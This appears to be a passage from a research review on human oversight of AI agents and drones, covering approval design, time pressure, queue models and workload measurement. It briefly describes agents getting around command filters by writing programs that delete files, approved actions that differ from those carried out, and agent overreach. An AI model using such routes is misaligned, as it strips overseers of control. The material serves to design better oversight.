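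Another option is to approve the agent's plan instead of each step. This reduces the number of requests, but the plan may leave out details that matter or differ from what the agent later does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering" showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the computer carries out. Approving a plan therefore works best if the software can stop the agent when it departs from the plan.

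Checks partway through a task may offer a compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirmation at intermediate points to a single confirmation at the end. A developer who finds a wrong assumption halfway through can correct it before the agent builds more work on it. But preference is weaker evidence than a count of errors caught. The best number of checks probably depends on how hard the work is to undo.

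Mitchell and colleagues recommend slowing people down at important points, with interfaces that help them recover their situation awareness. They also want organisations to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and preserve their skills. Such pauses are compatible with sending fewer requests overall, but adding one to every request would probably bring back the pressure to click through requests.

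### Approval by risk

An operator could also save attention for the decisions where a mistake would do most harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a procedure in which software always blocks actions on a list of dangerous ones, automatically allows those it classes as low-risk, and refers the rest to a person. It classifies actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. For example, the software could allow an agent to read a file within the project, but might require approval for deleting a customer database without a backup, or block it.

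The savings depend on sorting the actions correctly. If the software classes too many as risky, the operator is soon clicking through requests again, and if it classes too few, a harmful action goes ahead without a request. Zhong and colleagues found that in 52 of their 290 reports, filters had failed because they checked the text of a command and not its effect. A rule against the usual command for deleting files does not stop an agent from writing a short program that deletes them. An allowed command can also do harm when the agent adds unusual arguments.

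*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce requests. Letting users permanently allow an action cuts fatigue but gradually widens what the agent can do without supervision. Confining the agent to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, also reduces requests, but only if someone has set the limits correctly. The paper describes only screening that adapts to risk as offering both low fatigue and high security, and it found no commercial product that used such screening. Products do use fixed lists of allowed and blocked commands, but the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues show how easily those lists can fail.

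A 2026 trial by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared rules written by users with approving each action and with automated review by an AI model. According to Salerno and colleagues, its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Users' rules blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the agent should have done, than either alternative, even though users know which consequences they care about. People had explicitly approved most of the overreach while the agent was running.

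The result is a problem for any system that relies on a person to catch cases the rules don't settle. One possible rule was to ask the user when the situation arose, which postpones the judgement until a time when the user may be busier. But requiring approval for every action blocked more overreach in the same trial, so the result doesn't show that human approval is useless.

The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, which rewards good performance and reduces the operator's routine work. But an agent can complete hundreds of routine tasks without meeting the unusual case in which it most needs to consult its operator. A good record on reversible actions is therefore weak evidence for letting the agent take irreversible ones without approval.

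### Showing consequences instead of commands

An approval request is easier to judge when it shows what the action will do than when it shows only a command. But most approval requests in current products are a single line containing a raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. The operator has to work out the consequences from that line, and sometimes can't, because they depend on another file that the command runs.

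Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that directly records the effects of an agent's commands. An agent can run a command without asking, but any changes to files remain provisional. The agent then sees which files the command created, altered or deleted, and can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and decides whether to keep them. Because a password leak cannot be undone, the agent still needs the user's approval before reading sensitive files. Each request names the file, and the user can apply the decision to that file whatever command the agent uses next.

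The researchers tested the system on 112 routine tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The average number of requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4, and the success rate was 99 per cent, compared with 98 without the system. OpenAI's agent, Codex, also averaged 0.4 requests per task by working in a sandbox and asking to leave it when necessary, but those requests still showed commands.

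Another test used 11 commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Without the file system, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they looked like a normal part of the task, but the changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them.

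In both tests, a program answered the requests in place of a person and always allowed the action, so the results measure how often the system would interrupt someone but not how well that person would decide. The count of requests also leaves out the final review. If an agent changes 200 files, reading the list could take longer than answering the requests it replaced, and a tired user may approve the whole list at once. Reversible changes do let the user choose when to review them. An operator with three agents can finish helping one before reviewing another's work, as long as no later work depends on the unreviewed changes.

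Even an accurate account of one action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. Suppose an agent has permission to read a customer list and to email a supplier. Each action is harmless on its own, but if the agent puts the list in the email, the company has leaked its customers' details. An operator who approves the email needs to see that it contains data from the list, so the software has to track where the data came from. Otherwise the operator has to remember what the agent read earlier, and with three agents running, the operator may have been answering another agent's question when that happened.

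## How a shortage of time becomes a wrong or missing decision

However clearly a request describes its consequences, the operator still has to answer it in time. Researchers express time pressure as a ratio:

time pressure = time required / time available

Time pressure can be measured as the time an operator needs divided by the time available. If a drone needs an answer within 60 seconds and the operator needs 30 seconds to give one, the ratio is 0.5. If the ratio is above 1, the operator can't finish in time without working differently. *Operator work load* tested three measures of mental workload with a large interactive computer system. The ratio and people's own ratings of time stress were both significant and easy to use. In 1997, researchers who simulated air traffic control proposed that the ratio determines both how heavy the work feels and how well people do it.

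Utilisation is an average over a whole session, so a low figure does not rule out time pressure on a single decision. An operator who is busy for 40 per cent of an hour may still face a decision that takes 90 seconds when only 60 are available.

### Where the time goes

The time budget starts running when the problem arises, even if the operator hasn't started work on it. Before the time runs out, the operator has to notice that the drone needs help, recall what it was doing, decide what to do and enter a command, and the drone has to carry out the command.

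Suppose a drone is drifting towards a cliff and will hit it in 60 seconds. The operator notices after 10 seconds, then needs the usual 20 seconds of interaction time to recall the situation, decide what to do and enter the command. The drone takes 15 seconds to turn away. The total is 45 seconds, so time pressure is 45/60, or 0.75. If the operator first has to finish 20 seconds of work on another drone, the total is 65 seconds and the drone hits the cliff, although nobody made a mistake or worked slowly.

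The delay before an operator notices a problem can be longer than all the other delays combined. In their four-drone experiment, Cummings and Mitchell recorded an average of 264 seconds during which a drone needed help and the participant had not realised it, compared with 82 seconds for working out and entering solutions and 35 seconds for queueing. Some participants forgot to arm and fire a weapon and left the drone circling. Others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. All these times varied widely, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so problems developed more quickly than they would on a real mission.

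*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures for ships from outside the laboratory. They come from a survey of 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command a ship, about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. A captain called to the bridge resembles the supervisor of an autonomous ship, because both have to take over, with little warning, a ship that has been running without them.

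| | Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Time budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 min | 10.3 min | 0.31 |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 min | 8.1 min | 0.38 |

These ratios overstate the spare time because they leave out the time needed to decide and act. Some captains also reported needing much longer than average. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. The longest answer was ten minutes, more than the average time budget for the most stressful calls. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

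Captains also depended on the information they got when they arrived. Of the 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover had been effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and automatic messages. Someone taking over from an autonomous ship would get no handover from an officer.

The survey relies on memory, and its times include the walk to the bridge, whereas a remote operator would probably already be at a console. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that put a safe takeover at around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room.

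### How often the operator is too late

The queue model from the earlier example can show how often an operator misses a deadline. If requests keep arriving at the same rate, the share still unresolved after t seconds is

share too late = exp(−(μ − λ)t)

The service rate, μ, is the number of requests the operator can resolve per second, and the arrival rate, λ, is the number that come in per second. If each request takes 20 seconds to resolve, μ is 1/20, or 0.05. If each drone sends one request every 200 seconds, λ is n/200 for n drones. With four drones and a time budget of 60 seconds, the share is exp(−(0.05 − 0.02) × 60) = exp(−1.8), or 17 per cent.

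The last column of the table uses the closed queue.

| Drones | Utilisation if requests keep arriving | Too late if requests keep arriving | Too late if waiting drones send no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 17% | 11% |
| 7 | 70% | 41% | 22% |
| 9 | 90% | 74% | 34% |

These failures may not show in the average resolution time. With seven drones in the closed queue, requests take an average of 39 seconds to resolve, well within the time budget, but the operator is too late for more than a fifth of them. Even with a single drone, the operator is sometimes too late, because a few requests take more than a minute to resolve.

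All these figures assume that the operator notices every request at once and that the drones respond instantly. If a drone needs 15 seconds to carry out a command, the operator has only 45 seconds to issue it. When requests keep arriving, the share resolved too late then rises from 17 to 26 per cent for four drones and from 41 to 51 per cent for seven.

With seven drones, the operator reaches the 70 per cent utilisation at which performance tends to suffer. Part of the evidence for that limit comes from a 2007 study, co-written by Cummings, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes a simulator for the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile that delivered its secondary questions by instant message, since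 Navy ships already used chat.

With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness fell. The study compared this with air traffic control, where controllers perform worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. It proposed 70 per cent utilisation as a limit that might apply generally and help organisations decide how many people a job needs.

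The queue model suggests that a single utilisation limit may not suit every job. At 70 per cent utilisation, the operator in the example is too late for 74 per cent of requests if the time budget is 20 seconds, 41 per cent if it is 60 seconds, and about 1 per cent if it is five minutes. With only four drones and a 20-second budget, the operator is too late for 55 per cent of requests despite being idle more than half the time. Utilisation also leaves out how difficult each task is and how often the operator switches between tasks. The 70 per cent limit is a reasonable warning sign for jobs like the missile task, but an operator with very short deadlines may need to be far less busy.

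### What people do when time runs short

Real people adapt to time pressure, unlike the operator in the queue model, who works at the same pace however many drones are waiting. In *Understanding the causes of adapting and failing to adapt to time pressure*, Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018) had people classify several stimuli at once. One study varied the number and complexity of the stimuli, and another varied their number and the deadline. The researchers found that people can adapt by processing information faster, through effort or arousal, by becoming less cautious and answering on less evidence, or by leaning towards one of the possible answers.

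In a study of managers, Summers (2020) drew on laboratory research to predict four responses to time pressure: attending only to important information, working faster, relying on intuition, and challenging or ignoring the deadline. People in a hurry also tend to switch to simpler decision rules. An operator with time might compare the fuel, distance and camera quality of all four drones before choosing one to inspect an object. Under pressure, the same operator might send the nearest drone that has enough fuel. That will often be the drone the operator would have chosen after a full comparison, but not if its camera is poor.

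Asking for a later deadline works only if the operator foresees the shortage of time. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people who asked for a later time window were almost certain to get it if they asked 15 minutes ahead, but had no chance if the deadline was imminent.

Hurrying can reduce the total number of late and wrong decisions, even if it causes some mistakes. Suppose an operator with seven drones cuts the average interaction from 20 seconds to 15. If requests keep arriving at the same rate, the share resolved too late falls from 41 to 15 per cent. If one in five of the hurried decisions is wrong, another 17 per cent of requests are resolved in time but wrongly, for a total of 32 per cent. That is still better than 41 per cent, assuming that the slower decisions were all correct and that a wrong decision does no more harm than a late one. Hurrying stops helping when it makes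 about 30 per cent of decisions wrong, or sooner if wrong decisions do more harm than late ones.

Operators can save much more time by accepting whatever the agent proposes. If an operator approves each request in two seconds, seven drones take up only 7 per cent of the operator's time and almost no request is late, but the operator has stopped making decisions. Waiting times and utilisation therefore can't be used to distinguish a well-staffed control room from one in which people approve everything.

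*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical military system that keeps reassigning tasks as the status of units changes, with officers approving its recommendations. The speed of the system determines how many items each officer has to check, whatever the number of staff, and officers have the least time when operations are moving fastest. Approval rates may rise because the system has become more reliable or because approving has become a habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation. If rejections were rare, the organisation would still need to check a sample of the approved recommendations afterwards to tell whether the system was reliable or officers were approving out of habit.

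### Experiments with short deadlines

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) gave 32 navigators and video gamers either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event while supervising one or three simulated autonomous ships. Participants had watched passively for either 5 or 30 minutes beforehand, and only some had a decision support system.

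Each participant faced two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take over.

People performed worse with three ships than with one, worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and worse without decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers outperformed the other group overall. Monitoring for longer affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is weak evidence against Bainbridge's concern about monitoring, because half an hour is about as long as she thought a motivated person could keep up effective attention, and a working shift lasts much longer.

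Decision support may have helped here, unlike the scheduling recommendations in the 2008 drone experiment, because the operators were already facing an emergency.

The five factors have two levels each, which makes 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. This design efficiently tests each factor across the whole group, but it provides much less evidence about particular combinations. For instance, a study would need more participants to establish how much harder it is to handle three ships when the operator has only 20 seconds.

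Richard and colleagues conclude from studies of remote supervision that available time is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, and often matters more than experience. They cite the ship experiment, so their conclusion does not independently confirm its results. The captains' survey is consistent with their conclusion about experience, but it measured how quickly captains said they could take over, not how well they did so.

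Hazards developed even faster in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen people monitored a simulated autonomous car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it almost simultaneously. In the drone scenario, the others started about 50 metres away and flew at 15 metres a second, so they arrived in little more than three seconds. Participants had four camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both. The screens were off when they had only the vest.

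People reported lower situation awareness and higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the car. Participants rated the drone scenario as more demanding and said they understood it less well, but they did not report having less attention to give.

The vest improved ratings of situation awareness without increasing workload, whether or not the screens were on. People felt more aware with no picture than with four camera views, probably because three seconds is very little time to search four views and the vest gave the direction of each hazard immediately.

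The experiment did not test whether this would prevent a collision, because participants only reported what they had noticed and did not control the vehicles. They also rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed when they are not. A simulation contains the position of every vehicle, but a vest connected to a real drone would be only as reliable as the drone's sensors.

Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that vibration and other touch signals worked better than visual ones for asking drivers to take back control when their eyes were busy. They also cite research on vibrating seats that found a trade-off between how quickly drivers reacted and how steadily they steered. The time a driver takes to grab the wheel is therefore an incomplete measure of a takeover. The time a drone operator takes to open the controls is probably incomplete too, since the operator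 may open them before understanding the problem.

### What happens when nobody answers

If the operator is too late, management by consent loses the action and management by exception lets it go ahead unreviewed.

Suppose drones send 100 requests for permission to act, the operator is too late for 41 of them, and the drones' proposals are right 90 per cent of the time. About 37 of the 41 late requests then propose the right action and four propose a wrong one. Consent loses the 37 right actions and prevents the four wrong ones. Exception lets all 41 go ahead. If p is the share of late proposals that are right, exception does less damage when

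harm from a wrong action / loss from missing a right action < p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.9, the limit is 9, so exception is better unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as missing a right one. Exception is the better default when a drone proposes to descend towards a shape in the water, because a mistaken descent wastes some fuel and search time, while a missed one could lead to a death. It may be the worse default for firing a weapon, because hitting the wrong target may do far more harm than letting the right one escape.

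The share of right proposals has to be calculated from the late requests only, because requests pile up when something unusual happens, such as a squall, and the drones may judge such situations less well. If only 70 per cent of the late proposals are right, the limit falls from 9 to 2.3. A company that chooses management by exception because its drones are accurate on average may therefore be relying on them in the conditions where they are least accurate.

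A veto is also of little use if the operator has too little time to review the action. In the queue example with four drones, a 30-second veto period, as in the 2008 experiment, would run out for 41 per cent of the actions before the operator had finished reviewing them. A designer can sometimes avoid the choice by giving the agent a safe temporary action, such as circling or returning to base. Cummings and Mitchell note that most vehicles can follow such a contingency plan, though the mission is likely to suffer if the waits grow unexpectedly.

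Even when a system can't act without consent, a hurried person may approve a wrong action if waiting seems more dangerous. In the early hours of 23 March 2003 local time, during the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the Patriot's own.

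*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigation concluded that the battery's crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The battery was in what FlightGlobal (2004) calls autonomous mode, but the crew still fired the missile. If the threat had been real and they had held fire, they could have died. The system's classification therefore had much the same effect as a default, even though a person had to act on it.

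A shortage of time cannot explain the accident by itself. Ivor Caplin (2004), a UK defence minister, told Parliament that it had no single cause. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, though according to FlightGlobal it had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The British inquiry also named the Patriot's target classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training as factors. More time would have helped the Patriot's crew only if they had used it to check the classification against other information.

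### Agents that can wait

Software agents can often avoid deadlines by pausing until someone answers. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers, including the researchers, used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents spent 92.3 per cent of the total session time waiting for the user's next message. Some people left sessions open for hours or days, but capping each wait at one hour only reduces the share to 64 per cent. Half of the waits lasted less than 90 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than 20 minutes.

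Without these pauses, a user could not keep up with even one agent. Zhu and colleagues measured output in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In a typical step, Claude Code produced 46.8 tokens per second and Codex 33.9. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second. Dividing the agents' speeds by this reading speed gives the earlier figure of six to nine times.

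That comparison needs some adjustment because the output includes reasoning that the user cannot read, which made up about two fifths of Codex's tokens. Agents also write nothing while they run commands and use other tools, which takes up more than half of their working time.

The dataset's totals work out to about 4,800 tokens per request, and the average request took 4.3 minutes. Reading all of that output would take about 15 minutes. If two fifths of it is hidden, reading the rest would still take about nine minutes. A user who wanted to finish reading when the agent finished working would therefore need about twice the time available, a time pressure of about 2. Long and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic of about 3,200 words for a single user task. Code is also slower to check than ordinary prose, because the reader has to work out what it will do.

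Since the agent then waits, the user can take nine minutes, or an hour, to review its work. The delay does little harm, though after a long pause the company running the model may have discarded its stored copy of the conversation and have to process it again. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for one group of Claude models, this raises the cost of rereading a typical conversation from about 6 cents to about 79. During a long pause, however, a drone can run out of battery and a ship can run out of room to turn.

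But an agent waits only where it has been set to stop. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, agents averaged 10.8 tool calls per request, and half of the calls they timed finished within about 0.3 seconds. Someone watching the screen can't realistically veto a harmful command in that time. The software would have to hold the command back or keep its effects reversible, as YoloFS does.

Waiting also doesn't help when events continue without the agent. A crashed website stays down while a coding agent waits for permission to repair it. Cummings and Mitchell note that waiting can be extremely hazardous for an underwater vehicle that has to surface to communicate. An autonomous ship can slow down, but another ship may keep coming toward it.

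Greater autonomy can also shorten the time budget. Richard and colleagues note that when agents delegate work to each other, they act faster and on a larger scale, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. An operator may also need longer to find out what happened, because several agents have acted since the original mistake. Richard and colleagues also cite research that found higher automation tends to make people slower to recover when it fails.

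A pause helps more the longer it can last. If each drone in the coast search could hover safely for five minutes while it waited, an operator with seven drones would be too late for only about 1 per cent of requests, compared with 41 per cent when the time budget was 60 seconds. But the drones would search less of the coast, and a person in the water might not survive a five-minute delay.

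## Measuring spare attention with a second task

Software can log every command an operator gives, but not how much attention the operator has left. Someone supervising drones who hasn't touched the controls for 30 seconds may be resting, or may be working out why a drone is circling. A secondary task can help tell these apart. Attention is limited, so the more of it the drones take up, the less is left for the second task. If the operator also has to press a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder vibrates, they should respond more slowly, or not at all, when the drones need more of their attention.

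This reasoning works only if the drones perform equally well throughout. Suppose an operator responds faster to the vibrations after switching to a new display. If the drones perform as well as before, the new display probably takes less attention. If they perform worse, the operator may have moved some attention from the drones to the vibrations.

### Protecting the main task or loading the operator

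To measure spare attention, the experimenter tells the operator to put the drones first and respond to the vibrations only as far as they can. Participants in the box-pushing experiment received similar instructions.

The experimenter can instead load the operator deliberately, by telling them to keep up with the secondary task whatever happens and measuring how much their handling of the drones gets worse. This can reveal differences that a less demanding trial would hide. Two displays may lead to equally good searches because operators have enough spare attention to make up for the worse one. A demanding secondary task uses up that spare attention, as a squall or a busy radio channel might.

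### The procedure

The operator first practises both tasks, so that improvement with practice doesn't make later sessions look easier. The experimenter then measures performance on each task alone and on both together, varying the order between participants. The drop in performance on the secondary task when the operator also supervises the drones shows how much attention the drones take up. Finally, the experimenter checks whether the drones did as well with the secondary task as without it.

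Suppose the operator in the coast search does this in ten-minute sessions, with a vibration every four seconds on average, or 150 per session. These numbers are invented.

| Session | Mean reaction time | Vibrations missed | Mean time to resolve a drone's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrations only | 0.40 s | 3 (2%) | – |
| Four drones only | – | – | 27 s |
| Four drones and vibrations | 0.60 s | 15 (10%) | 28 s |
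| Six drones only | – | – | 34 s |
| Six drones and vibrations | 0.60 s | 45 (30%) | 45 s |

With four drones, the operator takes 50 per cent longer to respond to the vibrations and misses five times as many. The drones wait hardly any longer for help than they did without the vibrations, so the operator has maintained performance on the main task.

With six drones, the reaction time is still 0.60 seconds, but the operator now misses 30 per cent of the vibrations. The reaction time covers only the vibrations that the operator responded to, many of which probably came at easy moments, so the unchanged figure doesn't show that the two extra drones take up no attention. If the experimenter counts each miss as 2.5 seconds, a common time limit for responding, the average rises from 0.44 seconds with no drones to 0.79 with four and 1.17 with six.

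Even these figures understate the load with six drones, because requests took 11 seconds longer to resolve when there were vibrations. The operator gave the vibrations some attention that the drones needed. An operator who resolved requests as quickly as without the vibrations would probably have missed more of them.

### The detection response task

The vibrations in the example follow the detection response task, which the international standard *Road vehicles* (ISO 17488, 2016) sets out for measuring how activities such as phone calls affect drivers' attention. A signal comes at random intervals of three to five seconds and lasts up to one second. It can be a light on a headband, a light in front of the driver or a vibration on the skin. A button press counts as a hit if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal starts. Slower responses and more misses indicate that planning,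 deciding and remembering are taking up more of the person's attention.

The standard also covers tests without driving, in which people respond to the signals while doing only the task under study. The signals can also help locate busy periods, because five minutes contain about 75 of them, enough to compare an operator's busiest five minutes with the rest of the hour.

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) used the vibrating version on public roads in Maryland. The researchers, from Google and the consultancy Exponent, were testing Google's voice assistant, Gemini Live. Drivers missed 29 per cent of the vibrations when they were only driving and following a map on a screen. They missed 43 per cent during long conversations with the assistant, the same as during hands-free phone calls, and 52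 per cent during a difficult memory test.

Average reaction times were 0.89 seconds with the map, 0.99 with long conversations and 1.03 with the memory test. The conversations and the memory test differed significantly in misses but not in reaction times. Monk and colleagues caution that reaction times alone are not enough to compare tasks when people miss so many signals.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applied the detection response task, previously used with drivers, to programming. Twenty computer science students read short Java programs, with or without access to Gemini, and then answered questions about each program without Gemini. When they had access to the AI, their reaction times to the task's vibrations were 11.2 per cent longer overall, and they missed about 7 per cent of the vibrations instead of 3. Their scores on the questions were almost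 identical with and without access, and their NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly.

While the students had the AI, they may have been doing two jobs, understanding the program and dealing with the assistant. But their reaction times were still 6.9 per cent longer during the questions, when they no longer had it. White and colleagues suggest that students who had used the AI understood the program less well and had to work harder to answer. This is plausible, but the equal scores don't directly support it, and the researchers acknowledge that higher load can also reflect deeper engagement. The longest programs had only about 70 lines, so there was little the AI could help with.

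The students without AI missed 3 per cent of the vibrations, while the drivers missed 29 per cent even in their easiest condition. Miss rates are therefore useful for comparing tasks within one setting, but a rate measured in a car can't serve as a limit for a drone control room.

### Arithmetic, memory and embedded tasks

Mental arithmetic and memory tasks take up more attention than pressing a button. Drivers in Monk and colleagues' memory test judged whether a sum such as 6/3 + 1 = 3 was correct and then heard a word to remember. After two to five rounds, they had to recall the words in order. This kind of task is useful for adding to people's workload, because they have to keep the words in mind while doing everything else. It is less useful for finding out when their attention ran short, since a forgotten word could result from overload at any point in the sequence.

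An embedded secondary task is one that could be part of the operator's job, such as answering a commander's questions. Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment and the bomb-search experiment by Whetten and colleagues both used such questions. Operators have an obvious reason to answer them, and the task needs no extra equipment.

Embedded tasks usually give fewer measurements, however. A question every two minutes gives five in a ten-minute session, compared with about 150 signals in the detection response task. An operator who is slow to say which drone has the least fuel may be busy or may have lost track of the fuel levels. The question also reminds them to check the levels, so it can improve the situation awareness that the experimenter wanted to observe.

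### Measuring neglect time

A secondary task can also help measure how long an agent can run alone. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Students could work with a robot for as long as they liked, but the software then stopped them from returning to it for a randomly chosen period. This period was 10 to 60 seconds for robots that followed a series of waypoints and 5 to 30 seconds for robots that had instructions only for the next junction.

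Meanwhile, the student guided a second robot, or did two-digit sums if both robots were unavailable. The sums were meant to occupy the student's attention and memory, so that returning to a robot would take as much effort as in a busy job. The software measured how fast each robot approached its goal, as a share of the fastest progress it could have made.

This produced one curve for how performance fell while a robot was alone and another for how it recovered when the student came back. After 30 seconds alone, the waypoint robots were still working at about 40 per cent of capacity, while the junction robots had fallen to nearly zero. The recovery curve began with a delay while students worked out what the robot was doing. That delay gives a rough estimate of the reorientation time that Cummings and Mitchell could not separate from the rest of the interaction.

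To get neglect time from the curves, the designer has to choose the lowest acceptable performance. Suppose a drone searches at 90 per cent of its best rate after one minute alone, 70 per cent after two and 50 per cent after three. Its neglect time is three minutes if 50 per cent is acceptable, but two minutes if the search needs 70 per cent. A more cluttered environment also shortens neglect time, so a figure for a robot means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

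Crandall and colleagues tested whether such curves could predict a team's performance. They measured the curves with 13 people and used them to predict how long another 24 would need to reach nine goals with three robots. The predictions were close in the simplest mazes. In complex mazes, teams of mostly or entirely junction robots finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people placed the robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. The model did not account for this strategy because it assumed that the robots were independent.

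The researchers also repeated the measurement with a real robot in a condemned building. Eight people played Tetris when they were not attending to the robot. This time, junction control gave the better performance while people were attending to the robot, partly because the robot's estimate of its position was not always exact and it misplaced its waypoints. But performance under junction control still declined faster when people stopped attending to the robot.

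Forcing people to stay away from the robot gives a cleaner measurement of it, but removes their choice of when to return, and that choice also affects fan-out.

### The robotic-arm experiment

People sometimes do equally well on the secondary task in two conditions even though one condition is harder. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people use a simulated lunar robotic arm to move rocks onto a platform. With manual control, they steered the arm with a joystick. With gaze control, they looked at a rock or a place to put it and pressed a button to confirm, and the arm did the rest.

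In two thirds of the trials, participants also had to respond to an audio alert every 8 to 15 seconds. The easier alert was a connection test, which they could acknowledge with either of two buttons. The harder alerts reported high temperature or low oxygen, and each needed a different button. These harder alerts resemble an embedded task, since an astronaut would have to monitor life support anyway.

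People responded to the alerts about as accurately with gaze control as with the joystick. Their average response time to the easier alert was 1.42 seconds with both methods. For the harder alerts it was 1.54 seconds with gaze control and 1.67 with the joystick, but the study found no significant effect of control method. The alert results therefore don't clearly show that gaze control freed any attention. However, people rated their workload much lower with gaze control, at 18 out of 100 on NASA-TLX compared with 33 for the joystick. They also took less time per rock, 18 seconds with gaze control compared with 48 with the joystick.

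Having to respond to alerts slowed people down in the main task, which was moving rocks. The table shows how much longer they took to move a rock.

| Target and alerts | Slowing with the joystick | Slowing with gaze control |
|---|---|---|
| Large target, easier alert | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Large target, harder alerts | 20.2% | 7.1% |
| Small target, easier alert | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| Small target, harder alerts | 2.7% | 1.2% |

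The average difference between the methods was significant, but none of the four separate comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. People seem to have kept up with the alerts by giving less attention to the arm, as they would if told to put the alerts first. This could be detected only because the experiment included trials without alerts.

There may also have been too few alerts to detect a modest difference. At the average speeds and intervals, each person would have heard only about 20 with gaze control and 50 with the joystick. He and colleagues reported no baseline for the alerts alone, so it is unclear how much either control method slowed people's responses.

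Although gaze control involved a lower workload, it was less successful than the joystick when people had to place rocks in a small target area, succeeding 87.5 per cent of the time compared with 93.8 per cent.

### Different kinds of attention

The alerts were auditory, while controlling the arm mainly required the eyes and hands. According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several supplies of attention, and two tasks interfere more if they use the same sense, the same kind of thinking (spatial or verbal) or the same kind of response. For example, someone steering by sight can more easily answer a spoken question than read a map and press buttons.

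A spoken secondary task may therefore miss visual overload. An operator with four video feeds might promptly answer every question from the commander and still overlook a person in the water, because they can't watch all four at once. The detection response task has a similar weakness. In the 2013 driving simulator study *Sensitivity of Detection Response Task (DRT) to the Driving Demand*, Bruyas and Dumont found that reaction times rose when a listening task became harder, but did not distinguish easier tasks from harder ones when people did them by eye and hand.

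Experimenters can choose a secondary task that competes for the resource they want to measure. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) notes that a light in the person's view is the recommended signal for measuring visual demand. A vibration competes with neither the video feeds nor the radio, so a slow response to it suggests that the operator is busy thinking or choosing what to do. If experimenters don't know which resource will be overloaded, they can use a different secondary task in each of several sessions.

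### Extra work and shifting priorities

The secondary task adds work, and in the arm experiment it slowed people by up to a fifth. The experimenter can't simply subtract this slowdown, because the same alerts slowed joystick users more than gaze users. A light secondary task reduces the problem, and using the same one in every condition makes the comparison fairer. But if people in one condition are already close to overload, even a light task may overload them and exaggerate the difference between conditions. Sessions without the secondary task help show whether this has happened.

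Having to press a button can also distort the measurement. ISO warns that when a task needs one or more manual inputs per second, slow responses may reflect occupied hands rather than mental workload. White and colleagues therefore excluded the periods when students were typing, which happened only with the AI. Including them would have raised the increase in reaction time from 11.2 to 13.5 per cent. The exclusion was cautious in that experiment, but a drone operator may type most in an emergency, and excluding those periods could hide the peak in workload that the experimenter was looking for.

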